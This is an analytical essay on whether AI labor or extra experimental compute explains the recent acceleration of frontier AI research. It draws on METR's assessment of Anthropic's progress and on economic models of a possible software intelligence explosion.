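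It is harder to tell whether the agents have sped up experiments. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but available compute had also grown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Was judgment the limit?

The shadow evaluations are the clearest case in which more chips or hours would probably not have helped. The agents had both to spare, but they judged poorly which ideas deserved a proper test, which evidence was convincing and when to start again. METR's speedrun trial suggests a similar limit, because its agents ran many experiments on unpromising variations. This kind of judgment is part of research labor, but more copies of the same agent wouldn't necessarily provide it.

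Kirgis and colleagues' main evidence is only three runs on two questions. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time. A laboratory could make good use of such an agent, since thirty runs at about $1,200 each would cost $36,000 for model use, plus the chips for experiments, and should produce about three good papers.

The laboratory would still have to find those three among the thirty. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, although an outside AI tool recommended accepting some early ones. Since all the finished papers were bad, nobody knows whether either reviewer would recognize a good one. If AI reviewers could do so reliably, a laboratory could use more compute to make up for its agents' poor judgment, by running many attempts and keeping the best.

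The models are also out of date. Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in a research session, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model judged that Claude Opus 4.5 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and that Mythos Preview, released about five months later, did 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models' judgment therefore seems to be improving, though in early 2026 it was still well short of a researcher's good decisions.

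Newer models might do much better in the open-ended trials, but there is little clean evidence yet. Astra's score in InnovationEval probably came mostly from its memory of the SDPO paper. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its results may understate the abilities available to the company's own researchers.

The agents had far smaller budgets than a laboratory does. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 for six days. At $2 per chip-hour, the 3,000 GPU-hours in InnovationEval would cost $6,000, less than a third of what Anthropic spends per employee each day on all kinds of compute.

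Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more resources would have changed their results, because the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments. They expect extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. This is plausible but untested, and they acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The reviewers also knew an AI system had written the papers.

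Another uncertainty is how much frontier research resembles the open-ended trials. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The speedrun's history partly supports this, since shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of its 31x speedup. Two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations also expect fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but they don't think this alone would lead to broad self-improvement.

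Small budgets also make it hard to see how much compute poor judgment would waste at a laboratory. An agent can run hundreds of useless two-minute tests for a few thousand dollars, but if each test takes a thousand chips for a week, a few bad choices waste more compute than all of these trials used. Some questions need large training runs to answer, so even an agent with excellent judgment would have to wait for chips.

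## Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025 to October 2026

The agents in these trials had a few thousand dollars to spend and almost no help from people. Anthropic's researchers work with agents every day and have billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the company's recent progress is a better test of what AI labor adds to frontier research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI assistance. This is strong evidence that labor had been limiting the company's progress, unless the supply of chips for experiments also began growing much faster, in which case the extra chips explain part of the speedup.

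### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae, and published it on 5 November. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, records of which staff members contributed which advances, internal surveys, and figures on code output, spending on AI agents and training efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

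In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the cuts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. Those two parts would help most in comparing labor with compute.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR later reviewed the August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating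 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much faster the models improved

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

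The estimate depends a good deal on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to thezvi, one could still argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. One good idea could produce such a jump, whereas a faster trend needs a persistent cause.

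Lorica also reports that the figure falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. At that rate, a year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 23. The lower figure deserves some weight because METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a normal pace, and a baseline from several companies would correct for this. But other laboratories also use AI in their research, and combining their results with Anthropic's could hide a larger speed-up at Anthropic, whose researchers had the strongest internal models.

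AECI also measures performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check. The agent trials suggest that AI labor is most useful for improving this kind of score, so progress on vaguer tasks may have accelerated less. METR acknowledges this problem, but also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low, including the possibility that further automation is already speeding up progress again.

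### What METR ruled out

METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic still used more training compute each year, but the growth didn't speed up enough.

That finding doesn't cover experimental compute, which METR mentions only among the possible bottlenecks that it saw no sign of for the next 12 months. A laboratory that had just doubled its researchers' supply of chips might well show no shortage, so the lack of such signs doesn't show whether extra chips contributed to the past year's progress. METR may have examined the question in the passages that Anthropic removed.

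Some accounts of the report leave out this distinction and state METR's finding too broadly. Rodriguez writes that METR ruled out "more computing power", and The Indian Express summarizes the finding as "More compute is not the driver".

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. She doesn't list extra chips for experiments, but they could explain a lasting acceleration because a company can keep adding them.

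The staff interviews suggest that chips mattered. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked. Someone also credited "claudification" with letting people try many more experiments at once. These quotations come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, so their wording is less certain than if they came directly from METR.

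On this account, AI has greatly increased one kind of research labor, writing code, and left researchers waiting for good ideas and chips. Running ten times as many tests in the same period takes about ten times as many chips, unless each test is smaller or the chips were partly idle before. The interviews are therefore consistent with either a large increase in experimental compute or better use of the same chips. METR received data on how fully Anthropic uses its chips, but the public report doesn't settle which happened.

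### From a doubling to a tenfold labor uplift

If overall progress doubled, researchers' labor must have increased by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates the increase in three steps. First, a model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so faster algorithmic progress must account for all of the acceleration.

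Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute. If overall progress speeds up by a factor G and training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must speed up by

**m = (G − s) / (1 − s)**

For a doubling, m is 2.5 if training compute supplied a third of earlier progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

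Her second step accounts for experiments with a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experimental compute matter equally. If compute stays on its old trend, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The third step is that ideas become harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep increasing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks the labor uplift may need to be about 10x after several months at that pace, though she calls this very uncertain.

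The table applies her first two steps to other estimates of the overall acceleration, with s set to one half. It assumes AI caused all of the acceleration except any due to extra experimental compute. It leaves out the third step, which would raise the labor figures.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed if experimental compute stays on trend | Labor uplift needed if experimental compute rises by the same factor |
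| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 1.4x (with other laboratories' models) | 1.8x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 1.9x (main benchmark estimate) | 2.8x | 7.8x | 2.8x |
| 3x (METR's high figure) | 5x | 25x | 5x |

Squaring turns a modest uncertainty about overall progress into a very large one about labor. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on experimental compute, as the last column shows. If Anthropic increased compute as fast as labor, the main benchmark estimate requires less than three times the labor instead of almost eight.

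In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that 12x "lines up surprisingly well" with her estimate. But the plausible range in the table is so wide that many other poll results would also have been consistent with her estimate.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Cotra's 10x is also defined differently, as researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. An employee who reports a 12-fold gain may be thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does well, and may also count work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand.

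Still, a 12x increase in labor is compatible with a doubling of a laboratory's overall progress. In Cotra's second step, 12 times the labor speeds up algorithmic progress 3.5-fold. If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, overall progress would speed up 2.2-fold. Overall progress can speed up much less than researchers' productivity because the other inputs haven't kept up.

### Greenblatt's formula and Kwa's estimate from code

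Cotra's equal weights are close to those in Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 4 times the labor gives 2.1 times the progress, 10 times gives 3.5, and 12 times gives 3.9.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In it, Greenblatt offers a stricter definition, under which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work every hour without getting tired. He calls this fourfold "serial labor acceleration" and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached it. According to thezvi, he expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, well below METR's result.

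In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) asked how much more research value eight times the code would produce. The answer depends on how important code is compared with everything else researchers do, and on whether the extra code is useful. Kwa mentions that researchers may be writing code of no research value because doing it with AI is fun.

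If research output is proportional to code^w, where w is the weight of code, and the rest of the work stays the same, then eight times as much code doubles output when w is 1/3 and multiplies it by 2.8 when w is 1/2. Kwa concluded that the uplift to researchers was plausibly more than 2x.

Because research also depends on compute, he saw no conflict with the Mythos system card, in which Anthropic put its overall research uplift "well short of" 2x. Kwa guessed that overall uplift would reach 2x when researcher uplift reached about 3.5x, and Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly that result. Kwa thought this might happen within about a year, but METR's estimate suggests it may have taken about three months.

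Kwa's 3.5x and Cotra's 10x for a similar doubling differ partly because Greenblatt's formula describes software progress alone, while Cotra's estimate requires software progress to more than double because training compute hasn't accelerated. Cotra then adds more labor because ideas become harder to find. Kwa's estimate also shares a weakness with the Slack polls, since neither code output nor researchers' sense of their own speed measures how much useful research gets done.

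### Tadepalli's case for the chips

All of these calculations treat the growth of experimental compute as independent of AI uplift. Tadepalli objected on 28 November that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test would give them more chips. He had earlier shown how AI uplift alone could produce enough acceleration, so his objection is about what Anthropic probably did, not whether METR's explanation is possible.

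The argument follows from Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies research labor L by u, each unit of software progress is worth v to the company, and each unit of experimental compute K costs p. The company chooses K to make

**v · (uL)^0.55 · K^0.45 − pK**

as large as possible. It should keep adding chips until one more adds exactly as much value as it costs, which happens when

**0.45 · v · (uL / K)^0.55 = p**

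If v and p stay the same, so does uL/K. Experimental compute therefore grows by the factor u, just like labor, and progress grows by u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that includes the effect of the extra chips, AI's direct share is 44% (0.55 × 80%), the extra chips account for 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%. Barlark gives the same split. For an overall doubling, these shares correspond to factors of 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from the extra chips and 1.15 from everything else.

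Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this formula. The proportional response does hold much more widely. In the CES function, for example, the best ratio of chips to labor depends only on their costs, for any σ. But the split depends on how much labor matters. With constant chip costs, AI's part of the joint effect equals the labor exponent, so AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below half only if that exponent is below about 0.63.

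Most of the spending data point to a lower exponent. OpenAI's 2024 salaries and research compute implied 0.41, which would cut AI's share to 33%. Counting the same budget in the way most favorable to labor gave 0.64, which would put AI's share at 51%. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considered an exponent of 0.9, which would largely restore METR's figure, but rejected it as implausible.

A more basic weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring them. They can't be measured from Anthropic's accounts either, because the accounts combine experiments with other internal uses of compute. That combined total grew about fivefold in a year. Experimental compute was also already growing before the acceleration, so even a large increase can explain why progress sped up only if it exceeded the earlier trend.

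### If chips become more expensive

The assumption that chips have a constant cost is probably false. To get more, Anthropic has to outbid other buyers for new chips or divert existing ones from training runs and customers. It would first divert the chips that earn the least, so each further transfer would give up more earnings than the last.

To see how much this matters, let the cost of an additional unit of compute rise in proportion to K^θ. The company then adds fewer chips as labor grows, and AI's part of the joint effect becomes

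**(0.55 + θ) / (1 + θ)**

With θ = 0, this is 55%, as before. The table shows the result for steeper costs, first as a share of the joint effect of AI and chips, then as a share of the whole acceleration, assuming the joint effect accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time experimental compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
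| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15x | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 72% | 57% |
| 2x | 78% | 62% |
| 2.4x | 80% | 64% |

For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise by a factor of about 2.4 with every doubling. Barlark gives Tadepalli's figure as about 2.5. Such a steep rise seems unlikely, so he has good reason to think that chips account for a substantial share of the effect.

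His claim that AI's share is below half is much more fragile, because a cost increase of only 15% per doubling brings it to 50%. The rental price of chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, while Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly four times that of a year earlier. That is about 15% for each doubling of spending, if we ignore the difference in dates and the other companies driving up the price. An extra chip could cost more than its rental price, since a large buyer's added demand may raise the price of everything else it rents.

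The cost of using chips for research changes Anthropic's split between chips and labor only if it rises. A research chip might cost the company several times its rent in lost revenue from customers, but if that multiple stayed the same, Anthropic would still add chips in proportion to labor. A high cost therefore doesn't by itself weaken Tadepalli's argument.

Complementarity between labor and chips lowers AI's share. If better researchers gain little without more experiments, the company has a stronger reason to pay the higher cost of compute. According to Barlark, AI's share then stays below 75% even if the cost of extra compute quadruples with each doubling. With σ = 0.5, the cost must rise by roughly 30% per doubling, instead of 15%, to bring AI's share of the whole acceleration to one half, at least for small changes. The interview quotations about being limited by ideas and compute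 are a reason to take this case seriously.

Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust its experimental compute. AI gets 80% of the joint effect only if the company made less than a third of the ideal increase, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by so small an increase, because he thinks frontier laboratories reconsider how to allocate their chips every month. But AI's share of the whole acceleration reaches half even if Anthropic made about 73% of the ideal increase. It could easily have fallen that far short, because it ordered much of its current capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, before staff reported the largest gains from AI.

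Tadepalli's framework therefore makes a share of around 45% to 65% more plausible than either extreme. But METR's 80% may already exclude the effect of extra chips, or METR may have included that effect on purpose. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither the productivity gain nor the gain from extra chips would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Barlark reports this as Tadepalli's charitable reading of the 80%.

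The relevant scenario for policy is one in which AI improved as it did but the supply of experimental compute stayed on its old trend. On Tadepalli's original numbers, AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 1.36, instead of the 1.74 that AI and extra chips achieved together. He concludes that the evidence favors regulations that restrict research compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed caps on research compute and training compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli sees such caps as more promising if chips explain much of the acceleration.

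The conclusion holds even if AI's share is somewhat above half, since a cap would still remove a meaningful part of the speed-up. It depends much more on whether Anthropic expanded experimental compute beyond its old trend. The company could settle that question by publishing figures for its experimental compute over time.

### What Anthropic says about its own pace

Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development measures how much of the company's research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

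According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close human direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

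The 26% is the share of work that Claude led, not a measure of speed-up. If people spent no time on that work and the rest took as long as before, researchers would be only 1.35 times as productive. To reach Cotra's 10x, they would also have to do the other 74% of the work 7.4 times as fast. That is possible, because Claude helps with most of it, but much of the claimed uplift would have to come from work that people still direct closely. The required speed-up is probably even higher, because people might not have done some of the Claude-led work without Claude.

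Anthropic's published estimates of its acceleration have risen during the year. In the Mythos system card, it described the speed-up as "well short of" 2x. It later estimated 1.5x or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes, and 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the acceleration threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stricter safeguards to more capable AI.

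According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses that threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research instead of to compute or other inputs. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

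Both conditions are open to dispute. METR compares recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the fastest sustained rate. Tadepalli's argument is also relevant to the second condition, because an acceleration that comes partly from extra experimental compute may or may not count as caused by automation.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against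 its threshold.

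## What each answer implies for automating AI researchers

Anthropic's supply of chips was growing while its AI systems took over more of the research, so its acceleration can't show what AI labor would achieve alone. Many forecasts of automated research are about a more extreme case, in which a laboratory replaces its researchers with AI systems and research labor grows a hundredfold or more while the stock of chips stays the same. If AI progress then kept speeding up without new chips, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

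### The fastest possible pace

In the CES formula, the pace of progress is Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ). Suppose experimental compute K stays at 1 while labor L grows without limit. If ρ is below 0, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and the pace approaches a ceiling of

**(1 − a)^(1/ρ)**

times today's. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2, so even unlimited labor could only double the pace. The table shows the ceiling for other values.

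| ρ | σ | Ceiling if a = 1/3 | Ceiling if a = 0.5 | Ceiling if a = 0.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 58x | 1,024x | 27,000x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.6x | 32x | 165x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.8x | 5.7x | 13x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.25x | 4x | 7.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5x | 2x | 2.8x |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests *a* = 1/3. OpenAI's 2024 spending implied a value of at most 0.64. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, uses equal weights throughout and treats *a* as less important than ρ. But for ρ = −0.2, the ceiling rises from about 8x to 165x as *a* goes from 1/3 to 0.64, its plausible range.

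A high ceiling may also be out of reach in practice. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up progress only about 10-fold, and reaching half of the 32x ceiling takes about 14,000 times as much labor. With equal weights and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2x, and ten times as much labor gets within 10% of it.

The ceiling limits the pace of progress but not how far it can go. A laboratory running at four times today's pace would at first make four years of algorithmic progress in a year. But ideas become harder to find, and once extra labor stops helping, nothing offsets that difficulty, so progress slows.

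### When progress speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the feedback with a laboratory that at first has one AI researcher producing one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

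Now suppose the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency grows by only half, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Software has limits, so the acceleration would stop at some point, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The two cases differ in the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Labor is the only input in this example, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

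Experiments raise the threshold. Under Cobb-Douglas, with experimental compute fixed, a doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and raises research effort by a factor of 2^a. To keep the pace from slowing, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency. Progress therefore accelerates only if *a* is greater than 1/r, or

**a · r > 1**

If labor's share is one third, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%, and r has to be above 3. With a share of one half, r has to be above 2.

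Progress could be fast even in a laboratory that fails this test. Eth and Davidson consider one whose first doubling after automation takes a month, with r at 0.7 and the threshold at 1. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r by comparing gains in software efficiency with the number of research papers in each field. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

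Both central estimates are above 1, so progress would accelerate if it depended only on labor. With a labor share of one third, the estimate for language models falls to 0.63, and only the top of its range is above 1. Labor's share would have to be at least 0.53 to keep the central estimate above 1, and most ways of counting OpenAI's 2024 budget put it lower than that.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort, since language models also benefit from ideas in other fields and much of the research at AI labs is never published. Ho and Whitfill's alternative measure, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, gives an r of about 1, which would fail the test whenever the labor share is below 1.

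Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They start from estimates for several fields, including 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for computer chess. Because these estimates mostly measure efficiency, the two raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would be fixed. This final range already accounts for limited experiments, so it should be compared with a threshold of 1.

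Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes these adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
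| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The cut from 4 to 3 is surprisingly small. The same paper's model gives labor and compute equal weight. If compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, half of the measured gains came from compute, and the cut should be from 4 to 2. With the later steps unchanged, the final estimate would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

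According to the paper, the cut is smaller because the number of experiments near frontier size didn't grow in the past, so little would change if it didn't grow in the future either. The conclusion therefore depends on which experiments matter, as Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ did.

In the paper's simulations, the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year is about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years is about 20%. The simulations assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so getting three years of AI progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They also assume Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling would be 5.7x, just below the 6x needed for even the three-year result.

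### Epoch's case and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI's case for strong bottlenecks draws on estimates of σ from other industries, because there is no good estimate for AI research. Forethought quotes its example, an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

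Davidson says he isn't sure how Epoch reached that figure, but the acceleration condition offers one way to get it. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ) percent, which falls as labor grows. Acceleration continues only while r times this number is above 1, so it stops when labor reaches

**L = (r − 1)^(−1/ρ)**

times its starting level. With ρ = −0.4 and r = 3, that is 5.7 times. Labor grows in step with software efficiency here, so acceleration does end before a tenfold gain, as it would for any r below about 3.5. With ρ = −0.2 and r = 3, it would continue until a 32-fold gain. If r is 2 or less, it never starts.

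Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that manufacturing is a bad guide because a washing machine factory can't do anything like running a smaller experiment, and has much less to gain from optimizing every step. Eth and Davidson say that, with the same chips, abundant AI labor could find bugs before an experiment starts, compare each result with all earlier ones, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear.

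He also objects that the CES formula treats progress as limited by its scarcest input. AI research has several routes to better models, including better data, better prompting and better software for agents. A laboratory with plenty of labor would choose whichever route needed the fewest chips. This is a good reason to expect progress to continue in some form, but the routes that need few chips may run out before those that need many.

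Davidson's other argument infers ρ from the maximum possible speed-up. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up progress 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't speed it up 30-fold. With equal weights, a maximum of at least 30-fold would rule out a ρ much below −0.2. With a labor share of one third, a 30-fold ceiling would require a ρ of about −0.12. The argument will persuade only people who share his intuition about the maximum, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe it is low.

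Some researchers' guesses support him. In one survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median estimate was six times the current speed, which already exceeds the 5.7x ceiling that ρ = −0.4 implies. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, researchers thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by only 40%. If progress follows Cobb-Douglas, that implies a compute exponent of about 0.22, less than half of Greenblatt's 0.45. But these are guesses, and few of the researchers have worked under such conditions.

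Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If half of that progress came from software, software would have to improve at an average of ten times its recent pace. With ρ = −0.2, this is possible if labor and compute have equal weights, which caps the speedup at 32x, but not if labor's share is one third, which caps it at 7.6x.

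### If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The CES formula describes how labor and compute combine at one moment, but it omits how ideas found this month make the same chips more productive next month. An alternative is to model the growth of the stock of ideas directly and let that stock improve both inputs while the number of chips stays constant.

Let S be the level of software. Each doubling of S multiplies the labor that a chip can supply by 2^δ and the useful experiments it can run by 2^γ. With a fixed number of chips, effective labor is then proportional to S^δ and effective experimental compute to S^γ. Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort is proportional to S raised to the power aδ + (1−a)γ, and progress accelerates if

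**r · (aδ + (1−a)γ) > 1**

The earlier condition, a · r > 1, is the special case in which δ = 1 and γ = 0. In that case, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that can run but doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it also halves that compute, γ is 1 and r only has to be above 1, whatever labor's share is.

Putting effective labor and effective compute into the CES formula combines the two approaches. When ρ is below 0, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the pace. The table shows the value that r must exceed, assuming δ = 1 and, under Cobb-Douglas, a labor share of one third.

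| How much a doubling of software efficiency increases useful experiments | Cobb-Douglas | Complements (ρ below 0), in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (γ = 0) | 3 | No value is high enough |
| By 41% (γ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Twofold (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, ρ does not matter because both inputs grow together, so neither becomes scarce. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models passes the test in that row and fails it in the top row. In the middle row, it passes in one case and fails in the other.

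Much of the disagreement over bottlenecks is therefore about γ. Davidson's point that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute experiments need implies that γ is close to 1. Someone who thinks only experiments near the size of frontier runs are informative would put it near 0, since better algorithms make the frontier model and the experiments more powerful together. The mixed evidence on transfer suggests a value in between.

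The value of δ is just as uncertain. If better software makes AI researchers smarter and also lets them run on less compute, doubling software efficiency could more than double the useful labor from each chip. With δ = 2, γ = 0 and a labor share of one third, r would have to be above 1.5 instead of 3. All of these exponents would also fall as software approached its limits, so an explosion could begin and then end.

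### Agents and experiments on the same chips

So far the extra researchers have cost nothing to run. In practice they need chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Suppose a laboratory's research chips, if they all ran agents, could supply 100 times as much labor as its human staff do today. It now has to decide what share x of the chips to give to agents. With equal weights in the CES formula, the best choice satisfies

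**x / (1 − x) = 100^(ρσ)**

The table compares the result with that of a laboratory that gets its 100-fold increase in labor from separate chips and keeps all its research chips for experiments.

| Relation between the inputs | Best share of chips for agents | Speed-up with shared chips | Speed-up if agents have their own chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 50% | 5x | 10x |
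| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | 32% | 3.2x | 6x |
| Strong complements (ρ = −1) | 9% | 1.7x | 2x |

Sharing chips between AI agents and experiments reduces the speed-up most when labor is most useful. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, sharing halves the speed-up because the laboratory gives up half of its experiments to run agents. If labor and experimental compute are strong complements, a few agents are enough, and the laboratory uses almost all of its chips for experiments.

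OpenAI has begun to make this trade. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%.

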